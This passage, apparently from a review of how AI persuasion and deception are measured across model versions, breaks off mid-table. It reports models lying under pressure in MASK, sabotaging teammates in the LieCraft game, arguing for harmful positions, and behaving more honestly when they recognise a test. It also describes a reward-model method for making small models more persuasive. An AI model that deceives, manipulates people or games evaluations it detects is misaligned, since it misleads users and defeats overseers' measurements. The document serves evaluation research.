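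These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few conditions. Treating each condition as one data point gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results for particular prompts are more informative. In the first experiment, prompts that told the model to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount. In the second, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies).

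One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A model can get supporters to act without changing their opinions.

A tester who measured only attitudes could therefore miss an increase in risk. If a new version became better at getting people to act on what they already believed, its attitude score might not change. Choosing a prompt by its attitude score could cause the same problem. The prompt with the highest attitude score produced the fewest signatures, so a test of actions needs its own elicitation.

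A study of whether people act should offer every participant the same action. Akbulut and colleagues showed people a petition that matched their final opinion, then counted signatures on the model's side. Participants the model failed to persuade could not add to that count, so the action score partly measured belief. The model's effect still varied with the type of action. On policy questions, the model increased willingness to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. In the investment task, it increased willingness to stake money but not to consult an adviser.

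The rise in signing between the two petition experiments, from 12.8 to 19.7 points, does not by itself show that newer models are better at getting people to act, because the second experiment also used new strategies and replaced two of the eight petitions. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were in both experiments, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare these models' results on the six shared petitions, using the one strategy common to both experiments. If signing rose just as much for these two unchanged models, the increase could be explained without newer models.

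## Using models in place of human subjects

The policy and donation trials against human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and in that time xAI alone released Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. A tester who needs a result for every version has to replace at least some human participants with software. In some automated tests, a language model plays the person to be persuaded. In others, models try to deceive each other in a game, or the tester checks whether a model lies or agrees to argue for something harmful. A tester can rerun any of these on the day of a release, but none of them measures whether a person changes their mind.

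### Simulated persuadees

A simulated persuadee is a language model that stands in for the person to be persuaded. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in this role. Llama rated its support for a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", received arguments from the model under test over one or three rounds, and then rated its support again.

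The scoring comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver:

Gain = v(belief afterward) − v(belief before)

Here v is how much the sender values the position that the receiver takes with a given belief. Cheng and You used the seven-point score itself as v, so a gain of 1 means that the receiver moved one step toward the sender's side. The theory concerns the selective release of true information, so the gain measures persuasion in general and cannot identify deception.

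Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04, GPT-4o 0.62 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.44. That order is plausible, but the size of the differences depends heavily on the receiver. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.2-3B, a far smaller model, for three receivers.

| Receiver | Gain by Llama-3.2-3B | Gain by DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
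| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-R1's lead is four times as large with the Llama receiver as with Qwen. Mistral is so easily persuaded that the smallest model moved it further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Changing the receiver between rounds could easily affect the results more than a new model version would.

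A developer could also train a model to do well against a known receiver. When Cheng and You trained the 3B model against the Llama receiver, its gain with Llama rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The training also raised its gain with other receivers, by 0.33 points with Mistral but only 0.06 with Qwen.

### A score based on divergence

A single position on a scale doesn't show how sure the persuadee is. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, instead compared the probabilities that a "skeptic" model gave to different answers before and after a "convincer" model argued with it. Each skeptic answered five differently worded questions about the same statement, because models' answers often change with the wording.

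The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Roy describes a signed version from an earlier benchmark called ConvinceMe:

Score = sign × ½ × [KL(before, M) + KL(after, M)]

M is the average of the two sets of probabilities. The sign is positive if belief moved toward the persuader's claim and negative if it moved away. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities P is from another:

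KL(P, M) = sum over all answers of P × log₂(P / M)

With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a skeptic gives "agree" a probability of 20% before the argument and 50% afterward. The average M is then 35% for "agree" and 65% for "disagree", so

KL(before, M) = 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.35) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.65) ≈ 0.078

KL(after, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.35) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.65) ≈ 0.068

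and the score is about +0.073. Other shifts show how the scale behaves:

| Probability of "agree" | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 15 points | 0.021 |
| 20% to 50% | 30 points | 0.073 |
| 65% to 95% | 30 points | 0.112 |

Doubling the shift makes the score about three and a half times as large, so a tester who reported only the divergence would exaggerate the progress of a new version. A shift of a given size also scores higher when it ends near certainty. Without a sign to show the direction of the shift, an argument that backfired would score as a success, and random variation in the skeptic's answers would look like persuasion. It is safest to report the plain change in probability alongside the divergence.

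### Deception games

A model wins a deception game by misleading other players, so the rules define success. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play in groups of five. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. Players then lay cards that help or harm the mission. The cards are shuffled before anyone sees them, so nobody knows who played which. After discussion, the cooperators can vote to accuse someone. Defectors earn a large bonus if they do enough damage without being caught. Even five cooperators playing as well as possible would cause that much damage by bad luck in about 9% of missions, so a defector has some deniability.

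The game uses the same rules in ten settings, such as a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest. Because players choose their own role, the game measures willingness to deceive separately from skill at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time when it defected. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 20% of the time and was less successful at deceiving.

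Olson and colleagues also tested open-weight models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. These altered models defected more often, especially the Gemma and DeepSeek ones, but were worse at achieving their goals.

To rank players who have met different opponents, game organisers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected share of wins for player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

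A player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of games. After each game, a player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse. Olson and colleagues used TrueSkill, a related system that handles games with more than two players and tracks how uncertain each rating is. Claude 3.7 came first with 33.7, ahead of GPT-4o with 29.4, and Gemma3-27B came last with 21.7.

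These ratings are relative to the other players. Suppose an unchanged model wins 64% of its games against last year's models and 50% against this year's. If the tester sets the average opponent at 1500 each year, the model's rating falls from 1600 to 1500. A real improvement in deception can also go unnoticed. Olson and colleagues found that models which deceived well also tended to be good at spotting deception. If every player is replaced by its successor, the defectors lie better but the other players also detect lies better, so the defectors' success rate might hardly change. New versions should therefore play against a fixed set of opponents.

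An overall rating may also not show which skill produced it. Claude's rating comes mostly from games in which it cooperated. Its cooperation rates in the ten settings imply that about nine-tenths of its defections were in two of them, the fantasy quest and a story about criminals. Its success as a defector is therefore measured from few games, mostly in unusual settings.

MakeMeSay, a simpler game from OpenAI, has been used to test three versions of Grok under the same protocol. The model being tested has 15 turns to make another model say a secret codeword without saying it first or letting the other model guess it. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the later card for Grok 4.20, the opponent is a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before answering. Grok 4 won 13% of games, Grok 4.1 won none, and Grok 4.20 won 8%.

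Low scores on the codeword test are not good evidence that the models are poor persuaders, because slipping a codeword into a conversation is a very different task from changing someone's opinion. In the human trials, Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 points, and Grok 4.20 was among the models that together outperformed elite debaters. Yet xAI concluded from Grok 4.20's low score that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

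### Tests of honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, which is different from whether it gets facts wrong. The tester first pressures the model to say something false, for example by having it play a company's spokesperson, and then asks it neutrally, in separate conversations, what is true. A judge model compares the answers and records a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. In the original tests, models lied in 20% to 60% of cases, according to a summary of the paper, and telling them to always be honest improved honesty by only about 12%.

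The MASK dishonesty score is the share of all questions on which the model lies. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a rule that counts the model as honest on a question if its answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent, because it then has no clear belief to contradict. This rule can make a more knowledgeable version look less honest. Suppose version A has a consistent belief on 60% of questions and lies on half of those, while version B has one on 90% and lies on 40% of those. A's dishonesty score is 30% and B's is 36%, although B lies less often when it has a consistent belief. The tester should also report the share of questions on which each version has a consistent belief.

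xAI has published MASK results for five successive Grok versions. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* supply the last two.

| Version | Dishonesty | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The fall from 27% to 0.67% coincided with a change in grading. MASK-Rectified no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Since many of the pressure prompts assign a role, this could account for much of the drop. The earlier fall to 27% is also hard to interpret. The Grok 4.20 card describes a modified test but gives Grok 4 the same 43% as the previous card did, so xAI may have compared a new score with an old one from the unmodified test.

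Only two comparisons, Grok 4 to 4.1 and Grok 4.5 to 4.6, clearly use the same form of the test for both versions, and dishonesty rose each time. If the rectified test has about 1,000 questions, like the public version of MASK, the second rise is from about 7 lies to 19. That increase is probably not due to chance, but it is far smaller than the apparent effect of changing the rules.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DeceptionBench*, cover more everyday situations. Their 150 scenarios include selling faulty products, faking qualifications and exploiting a relationship for money. In half of the prompt types the model acts for itself, and in the others it assists a user who might welcome a deceptive answer. The pressure increases over three levels, where the first is a neutral request, the second adds a reward or a threat, and the third continues over several turns while another model rewrites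 the prompt to make deception more likely. The researchers ask for the model's reasoning as well as its reply and check both for deception.

The third level tests both the model that rewrites the prompts and the one that answers them. If testers replace the rewriter with a better one, deception could rise without any change in the model under test. The written reasoning may also be unreliable, because the model produces it on request and may leave out what determined its reply.

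Both MASK and DeceptionBench measure propensity, so neither shows how convincing a model's lies are.

### Tests of willingness

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) is the FAR.AI test of willingness mentioned earlier. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the model talks with a simulated persuadee about 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions about cake to incitement to kidnapping. A third model checks each message for an attempt to persuade. The test doesn't score whether the persuadee changes its mind, so it doesn't need a realistic simulation, and it avoids the ethical problem of exposing people to harmful arguments.

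A model that refuses more often will score as safer even if it is no less capable, and refusals can be easy to remove. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful requests, but almost never refused after Kowal and colleagues trained it on harmful examples.

Researchers have rerun APE on many model versions, with erratic results. The later test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found no steady trend across successive releases of Gemini Pro. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on extreme topics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash did so much less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Releases under the same name also differed. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues reported that the latest Gemini 2.5 had an attempt rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions they had tested.

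Settings can reverse the comparison between versions. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of the plainly harmful statements at a low reasoning setting, but only about 25% at a high one. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for 35%, so a tester who used the high setting would have reported an improvement. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which called the exercise a research study, also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate from about 90% to 75%.

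xAI's audit of three Grok versions shows the same dependence on the prompt. In tasks where the model acted on its own, cooperation with misuse went from 16% for Grok 4 to 24% for Grok 4.1 and 18% for Grok 4.20. With an override of the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the rates were 16%, 20% and 32%. xAI attributes the last figure to Grok 4.20's better obedience to such instructions. The newest version was therefore safer than Grok 4.1 in ordinary use and more dangerous in the hands of someone who controls its instructions.

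Willingness and ability may also change together, and a test of one would not detect a change in the other. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro made more attempts to manipulate than earlier models but found no significant rise in success. FAR.AI points out that the average odds of a change in belief roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, though the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. There were too few human data to rule out a rise in ability.

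### Do simulated people react like real ones?

The evidence for simulation looks best when researchers ask models to predict averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. But those experiments tested very different treatments, and successive model versions may differ by only a point or two. If real effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the correlation is 0.9, the typical prediction error is still

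5 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.2 points

That is accurate enough to separate a strong treatment from a useless one, but perhaps not to tell which of two similar versions is more persuasive.

Models do much worse at predicting whether a particular argument will change a particular person's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views and mark the replies that succeed. Each pair had one successful reply and one unsuccessful one, and eight models were asked to respond as the original poster. Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

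Another person trying to answer for the poster would also make mistakes, so the models' imperfect scores are less worrying than the pattern of their errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the same ones (calculated from the published error rates). Replacing one with the other would make any persuader look much better or worse. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so adding models to the panel would not necessarily correct the error.

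Chen and colleagues found that people responded more to new ideas and confident wording, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If a new version of a model became better at exploiting fear, it might therefore persuade people more effectively without doing much better in tests against a simulated persuadee.

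Simulating people in conversations raises further problems. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the others shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. An ordinary language model playing the participant scored 65 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 81 for a simulation that tracked a network of related beliefs. But another model, GPT-5.4, gave these scores, so they measure what looks human to a model. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of the persuaders, which is a serious problem for a test meant to compare them.

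Realistic initial opinions may help models simulate how people change their beliefs. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of belief differed significantly from those of matched people unless the models received such opinions. Even then, some models differed significantly.

Cheng and You checked their Llama receiver with 45 people, who reviewed 149 transcripts and generally found its changes of position reasonable. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because observers can find a reaction reasonable even if they would have reacted differently.

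### How false trends arise

Most automated tests also need a judge, a model that flags replies containing a lie or an attempt to persuade. Suppose two versions of a model each lie in 10% of replies, but a different judge grades each version. The first judge misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, so it flags 9.8% of all replies. The second misses only 5% of lies but wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, so it flags 18.5%. The change of judge makes the second version seem nearly twice as dishonest as the first.

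If people check a sample of the replies, the tester can estimate both kinds of error and correct the score:

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second judge, the correction gives (0.185 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the correct figure. MASK's standard judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, agreed with people in 86.4% of cases. That percentage alone is not enough for the correction because it does not separate missed lies from false alarms.

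A judge may favour text from its own family of models. If GPT-4o were lenient toward writing that resembled its own, OpenAI's models would look more honest than they are, and would seem to become less honest when a judge from another company replaced it. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT-5.1, which was not among the models they tested, to label arguments. In LieCraft, GPT-4o both played the game and labelled the deceptive statements, but people who checked 100 labels without seeing its answers agreed with it closely.

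If an easily persuaded judge has to decide from a reply alone whether a claim is true, a more skilful liar may convince it too, and the version that deceives better will then receive a lower dishonesty score. Roy describes research by Wu and Aji in which both human and model evaluators rated fluent answers with factual errors above correct ones that were short or ungrammatical. MASK limits the problem by giving the judge a belief to compare with the reply, so the judge does not have to work out what is true.

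Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose two versions would both lie in 40% of ordinary situations but in only 10% of those they recognise as tests. If the older version recognises 10% of the test questions and the newer one 60%, they will lie on 37% and 22% of the questions respectively. The newer version will look much more honest, even though both lie equally often in ordinary situations.

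Claude defected mostly in the two most game-like settings in LieCraft, which shows how much the framing can matter. xAI counted how often Grok mentioned during an audit that it might be in a test. Grok 4 did so 10% of the time, Grok 4.1 8% and Grok 4.20 9%. These rates show no sign of a rise, but xAI notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### A procedure for repeated automated tests

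1. **Fix the judge and the persuadees.** Use open-weight models, keep copies of their files, and save their prompts and settings. Choose at least two persuadees from different developers and a judge from a family that is not under test. Keep one persuadee private, so that nobody can train a model against it.

2. **Run old and new versions together.** Give them the same statements, opponents, number of turns and effort settings.

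3. **Re-score old outputs when the judge changes.** Have both judges score the saved replies of every earlier version, and publish both sets of results. This is not enough when a persuadee or game opponent changes, because its replies affect what the tested model writes next. The older versions then have to hold new conversations, so the change must happen while they are still available.

4. **Check the judge against people at each generation.** Draw about 200 replies per version at random and have people label them without knowing the version or the judge's answer. If agreement is around 86%, the margin of error will be about 5 percentage points. Calculate misses and false alarms for each version separately, since a judge may handle an older model's style better than a newer one's. If lies are rare, label extra replies that the judge flagged and allow for this in the calculation.

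5. **Check the persuadees against people who are actually being persuaded.** *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers a useful design, in which models faced a rational computer program in one experiment and human participants with almost identical scenarios in the next. For each generation, the tester should run the same comparison between the new version and its predecessor on simulated and real people. The difference between the versions matters more here than the absolute scores. If people and persuadees disagree about which version is more persuasive, the tester should not use the simulated scores to claim a rise or fall.

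6. **Look for signs of test recognition.** Record every mention of a test, and rewrite some scenarios to resemble ordinary use more closely. If a new version behaves well only in the obviously artificial ones, its improved score may not carry over to real conversations.

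## What changes between versions besides ability

Suppose a tester runs the same persuasion trial on two versions of a model, and the newer one scores 3 points higher. The tester knows that the newer version is more persuasive under those conditions, but not why. Developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new version may be larger, and has usually had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It may also write longer replies, use statistics more than stories, or accept requests that the old one refused.

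Knowing why deception scores rise helps testers predict how the next version will behave. If scores rise because models get bigger, testers can estimate the next rise from the computing power a developer uses. If they rise because of post-training, a minor update could raise them more than a new generation of models would.

### How each change can move a score

Greater scale probably helps because larger models know more facts and stay on topic better. Post-training acts by changing the model's habits, including its default style, the length of its replies and its willingness to argue for what the user wants.

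*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shows that style can affect how persuasive a model is. Models moved attitudes by 8.34 percentage points when prompted only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.60 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. A new version that uses facts without being asked could therefore gain about 2 points over an old version that tells stories, even if the old one argues just as well when a user asks it for facts.

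Longer replies leave room for more claims. Across the prompts in the study, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If the claims cause this increase, a version that made five more per conversation than its predecessor would gain 1.5 points.

If a new version is more or less willing to deceive, its average score can rise or fall even when the quality of its arguments stays the same, depending on how the tester counts refusals.

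Whether a change in default style makes a model more dangerous depends on the user. Someone who types a simple request gets the default style, while a determined propagandist would have asked the old version for facts anyway. A tester can compare both versions on a bare prompt and then on one that asks for evidence. If the newer version does better only on the bare prompt, its default style has probably changed more than its ability.

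### The effect of scale when post-training is the same

The Levers study is the largest attempt to separate scale from post-training. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with the position before and after. The researchers assigned the model and the persuasion strategy at random and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

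They measured scale by effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's first, general stage of training. Their figures for open models match a common approximation:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the researchers had to rely on outside estimates.

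Comparing small and large commercial models would not isolate the effect of scale, because a company that spends more on computing may also spend more on post-training. The researchers therefore took open models that had completed only the general stage of training and trained them all on the same 100,000 everyday conversations, none of which were meant to teach persuasion. Any remaining differences between the models should come from the general stage, which includes the model's size and the amount and quality of its training text.

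| Model | Post-training | Estimated compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | same for all | 7 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same for all | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | same for all | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | same for all | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | same for all | 36,450 | 8.70 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | developer's own | 1,296 | 8.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | developer's own | 2,578 | 8.45 |
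| GPT-4o, August 2024 | developer's own | 38,100 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | developer's own | 38,100 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | developer's own | 210,000 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | developer's own | 464,000 | 9.05 |

These figures come from three experiments in the study, but the August version of GPT-4o scored between 8.43 and 8.62 in all of them, so rough comparisons are reasonable.

Among the models with the same post-training, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The fitted line for the first experiment is approximately

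Effect = 0.4 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute / 10²¹)

For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 8.8 points, close to the measured 8.70. The logarithm means every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, although each requires ten times as much additional compute as the last. The trend also appears within a single family. From Qwen1.5 0.5B to 72B, compute rose 180-fold and the effect rose from 1.24 to 6.26 points.

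Scale predicts differences between neighbouring models much less well. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 32B used nearly the same compute, but their effects differed by 2 points, and Qwen1.5 72B scored lower than Qwen1.5 32B. The second difference could be due to chance. Comparing two adjacent models can therefore suggest the wrong trend, as in the GPT-3 authorship quiz.

Across all the models, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase in scale (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among those that kept their developers' own post-training, it was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). That interval includes the 1.83 points found for the uniformly trained models, so the result does not show that scale stops mattering. But a direct comparison found that the gain from scale was 1.39 points smaller for the developers' models than for the others, with an interval that excludes zero (0.11 to 2.72).

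Errors in the estimated compute of closed models may explain some of this, since such errors tend to flatten a trend, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. Grok 3 used an estimated 358 times as much compute as Qwen1.5 72B. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, it should have scored almost 5 points more than Alibaba's own version of Qwen1.5 72B, but it scored less than half a point more.

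### Two versions of GPT-4o

The two dated versions of GPT-4o give a clearer idea of what post-training can do. The researchers assigned them the same estimated compute, yet the August 2024 version moved attitudes by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. Both took part in the same experiment with random assignment, so a change in the participants cannot explain the gap. Its margin of error is about 1.2 points. (The researchers also report a gap of 3.50 points, which appears to include conversations in which they used an extra method to make the models more persuasive.)

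At the study's overall rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the newer version would have needed about 95 times as much compute for scale alone to produce the 3.14-point gap. Moving to a new generation had no visible effect in the experiment that tested GPT-3.5 and the August version of GPT-4o together. Both scored 8.45, although GPT-4o used an estimated 15 times as much compute. The margin of error was about 1.7 points, so a modest improvement is possible. But a tester who examined only new generations would have missed the larger change between versions of the same generation.

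This comparison is limited because only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed. The evidence that post-training matters is stronger for Qwen1.5 72B, because the researchers could start from the published model. It scored 6.26 points after their general training and 8.68 after its developer's own training, a difference of 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 1.6.

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o apparently made it better at producing large amounts of evidence on request, or more likely to do so. A new default style does not seem to explain the improvement, because the newer version's lead was largest when the prompt asked for information, which is when a difference in defaults should matter least. With that prompt, the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, a significantly larger increase than the August version's.

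### Training a small model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. In one method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no significant effect on persuasion (a gain of 0.26 points).

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The study's preprint reports that this raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. By the trend for uniformly trained models, a gain of 3 points would otherwise require about 44 times as much compute.

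The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, but the complete system also needed GPT-4o to judge the replies and tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants to train the judge. A lone fraudster would struggle to collect that data. Building such a system would be much easier if someone published a trained reward model.

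Commercial models gained less from the same method, an average of 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from. A version's score with its ordinary settings may therefore understate how persuasive someone could make it, especially for small open models.

Giving models information such as a participant's initial opinion, age and politics, so that they could tailor the conversation, raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, a smaller effect than many people had feared.

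### What happened to accuracy

When post-training was the same, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Models post-trained by their developers did not follow that pattern. In one experiment, fact-checking software rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The share for GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points lower.

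The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Asking for information had a similar effect, with 62% of the March version's claims accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. Training on past conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models significantly more persuasive.

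The models may have persuaded people because they made things up, or they may have made more mistakes because they were producing so many claims. The evidence weakly favours the second explanation. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, and it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show much about whether false claims persuade people.

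People heard more falsehoods from the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. These had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, although they were only about 70% more persuasive than average.

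The fact-checking software may introduce error into comparisons between versions. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages in that check came from the August version of GPT-4o. If the March version cited more recent or more obscure facts, the software may have rejected some true claims, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole 12.5-point drop.

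### Earlier evidence from single messages

In April 2024, Anthropic compared how persuasive five of its models were. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims were about subjects on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. Among the larger models, Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive, followed by Claude 2 and then Claude 1.3. Among the smaller ones, Claude 3 Haiku was more persuasive than Claude Instant 1.2.

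Anthropic's test compared successive versions directly, using the same task and prompts throughout, and the results fit the idea that ability rises steadily. But the order alone is weak evidence, because if all five models had been equally persuasive, chance would still have put both groups in order of age one time in 12. Anthropic also changed scale and training between generations, so we can't tell from the results which was responsible for any rise. The most persuasive of the four prompts allowed the model to invent facts and sources, so the scores may partly reflect how readily each version did that.

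In the same spring, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. They gave 22 open models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the same general training, and added GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each participant in the AI group read one message of about 200 words. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or

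1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

for a model ten times as large. This is not directly comparable with the 1.83 points in the Levers study, which measured compute instead of parameters.

The gains came mostly from bringing poor models up to a basic standard. Hackenburg and colleagues scored whether each message was readable, on topic and in favour of the right side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so larger models could not score higher, and neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5 7B. Message length did not significantly predict persuasion either, but the researchers had asked every model for about the same length.

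A 200-word message gives a better model little room to be more persuasive than a weaker one. In a conversation, it can answer objections and keep adding evidence. In the Levers study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Results from single messages may therefore understate how much newer versions improve in conversation.

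The single-message study also found some evidence against a large role for post-training. In a pilot with 2,325 people, four versions of Llama 2 7B showed no significant difference in persuasion. Three had been trained on different sets of general examples, and the fourth had Meta's own post-training. A pilot of that size could have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points, but the result suggests that ordinary changes in training data do not always matter much.

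### Why the meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models (p = .596). This seems at first to contradict the idea that some models persuade better than others.

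The seven studies had 17,422 participants, but the comparison between model families used only 12 effect estimates: five for GPT-3 from three studies, four for GPT-4 from two, and three for Claude from two. The studies differed in topic, method and the skill of the human persuaders, which made their results vary far more than they would by chance. Recruiting more people for the same seven studies would not have removed that variation, because averaging it out requires more studies.

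The estimated difference between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families was 0.06 standard deviations in favour of GPT-4, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.25. An estimated difference smaller than about 0.19 could not have been statistically significant, and a real difference would have needed to be about 0.27 for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.27 is almost 7 points. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would be only 0.13 standard deviations, so this analysis would probably have missed it.

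Model family also overlapped with format, since every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversations. When the researchers adjusted for format and topic, GPT-3 models came out significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 models, the reverse of the first estimate. The researchers warn that this result may be unreliable because they fitted six parameters to 12 data points. The analysis also grouped GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could not have detected a change between those versions.

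### What to expect from the next version

The evidence supports two accounts of how persuasion changes. In one, ability rises steadily with scale. In the other, developers' choices in post-training matter more. They lead to different expectations:

| Next version | If scale matters most | If post-training matters most |
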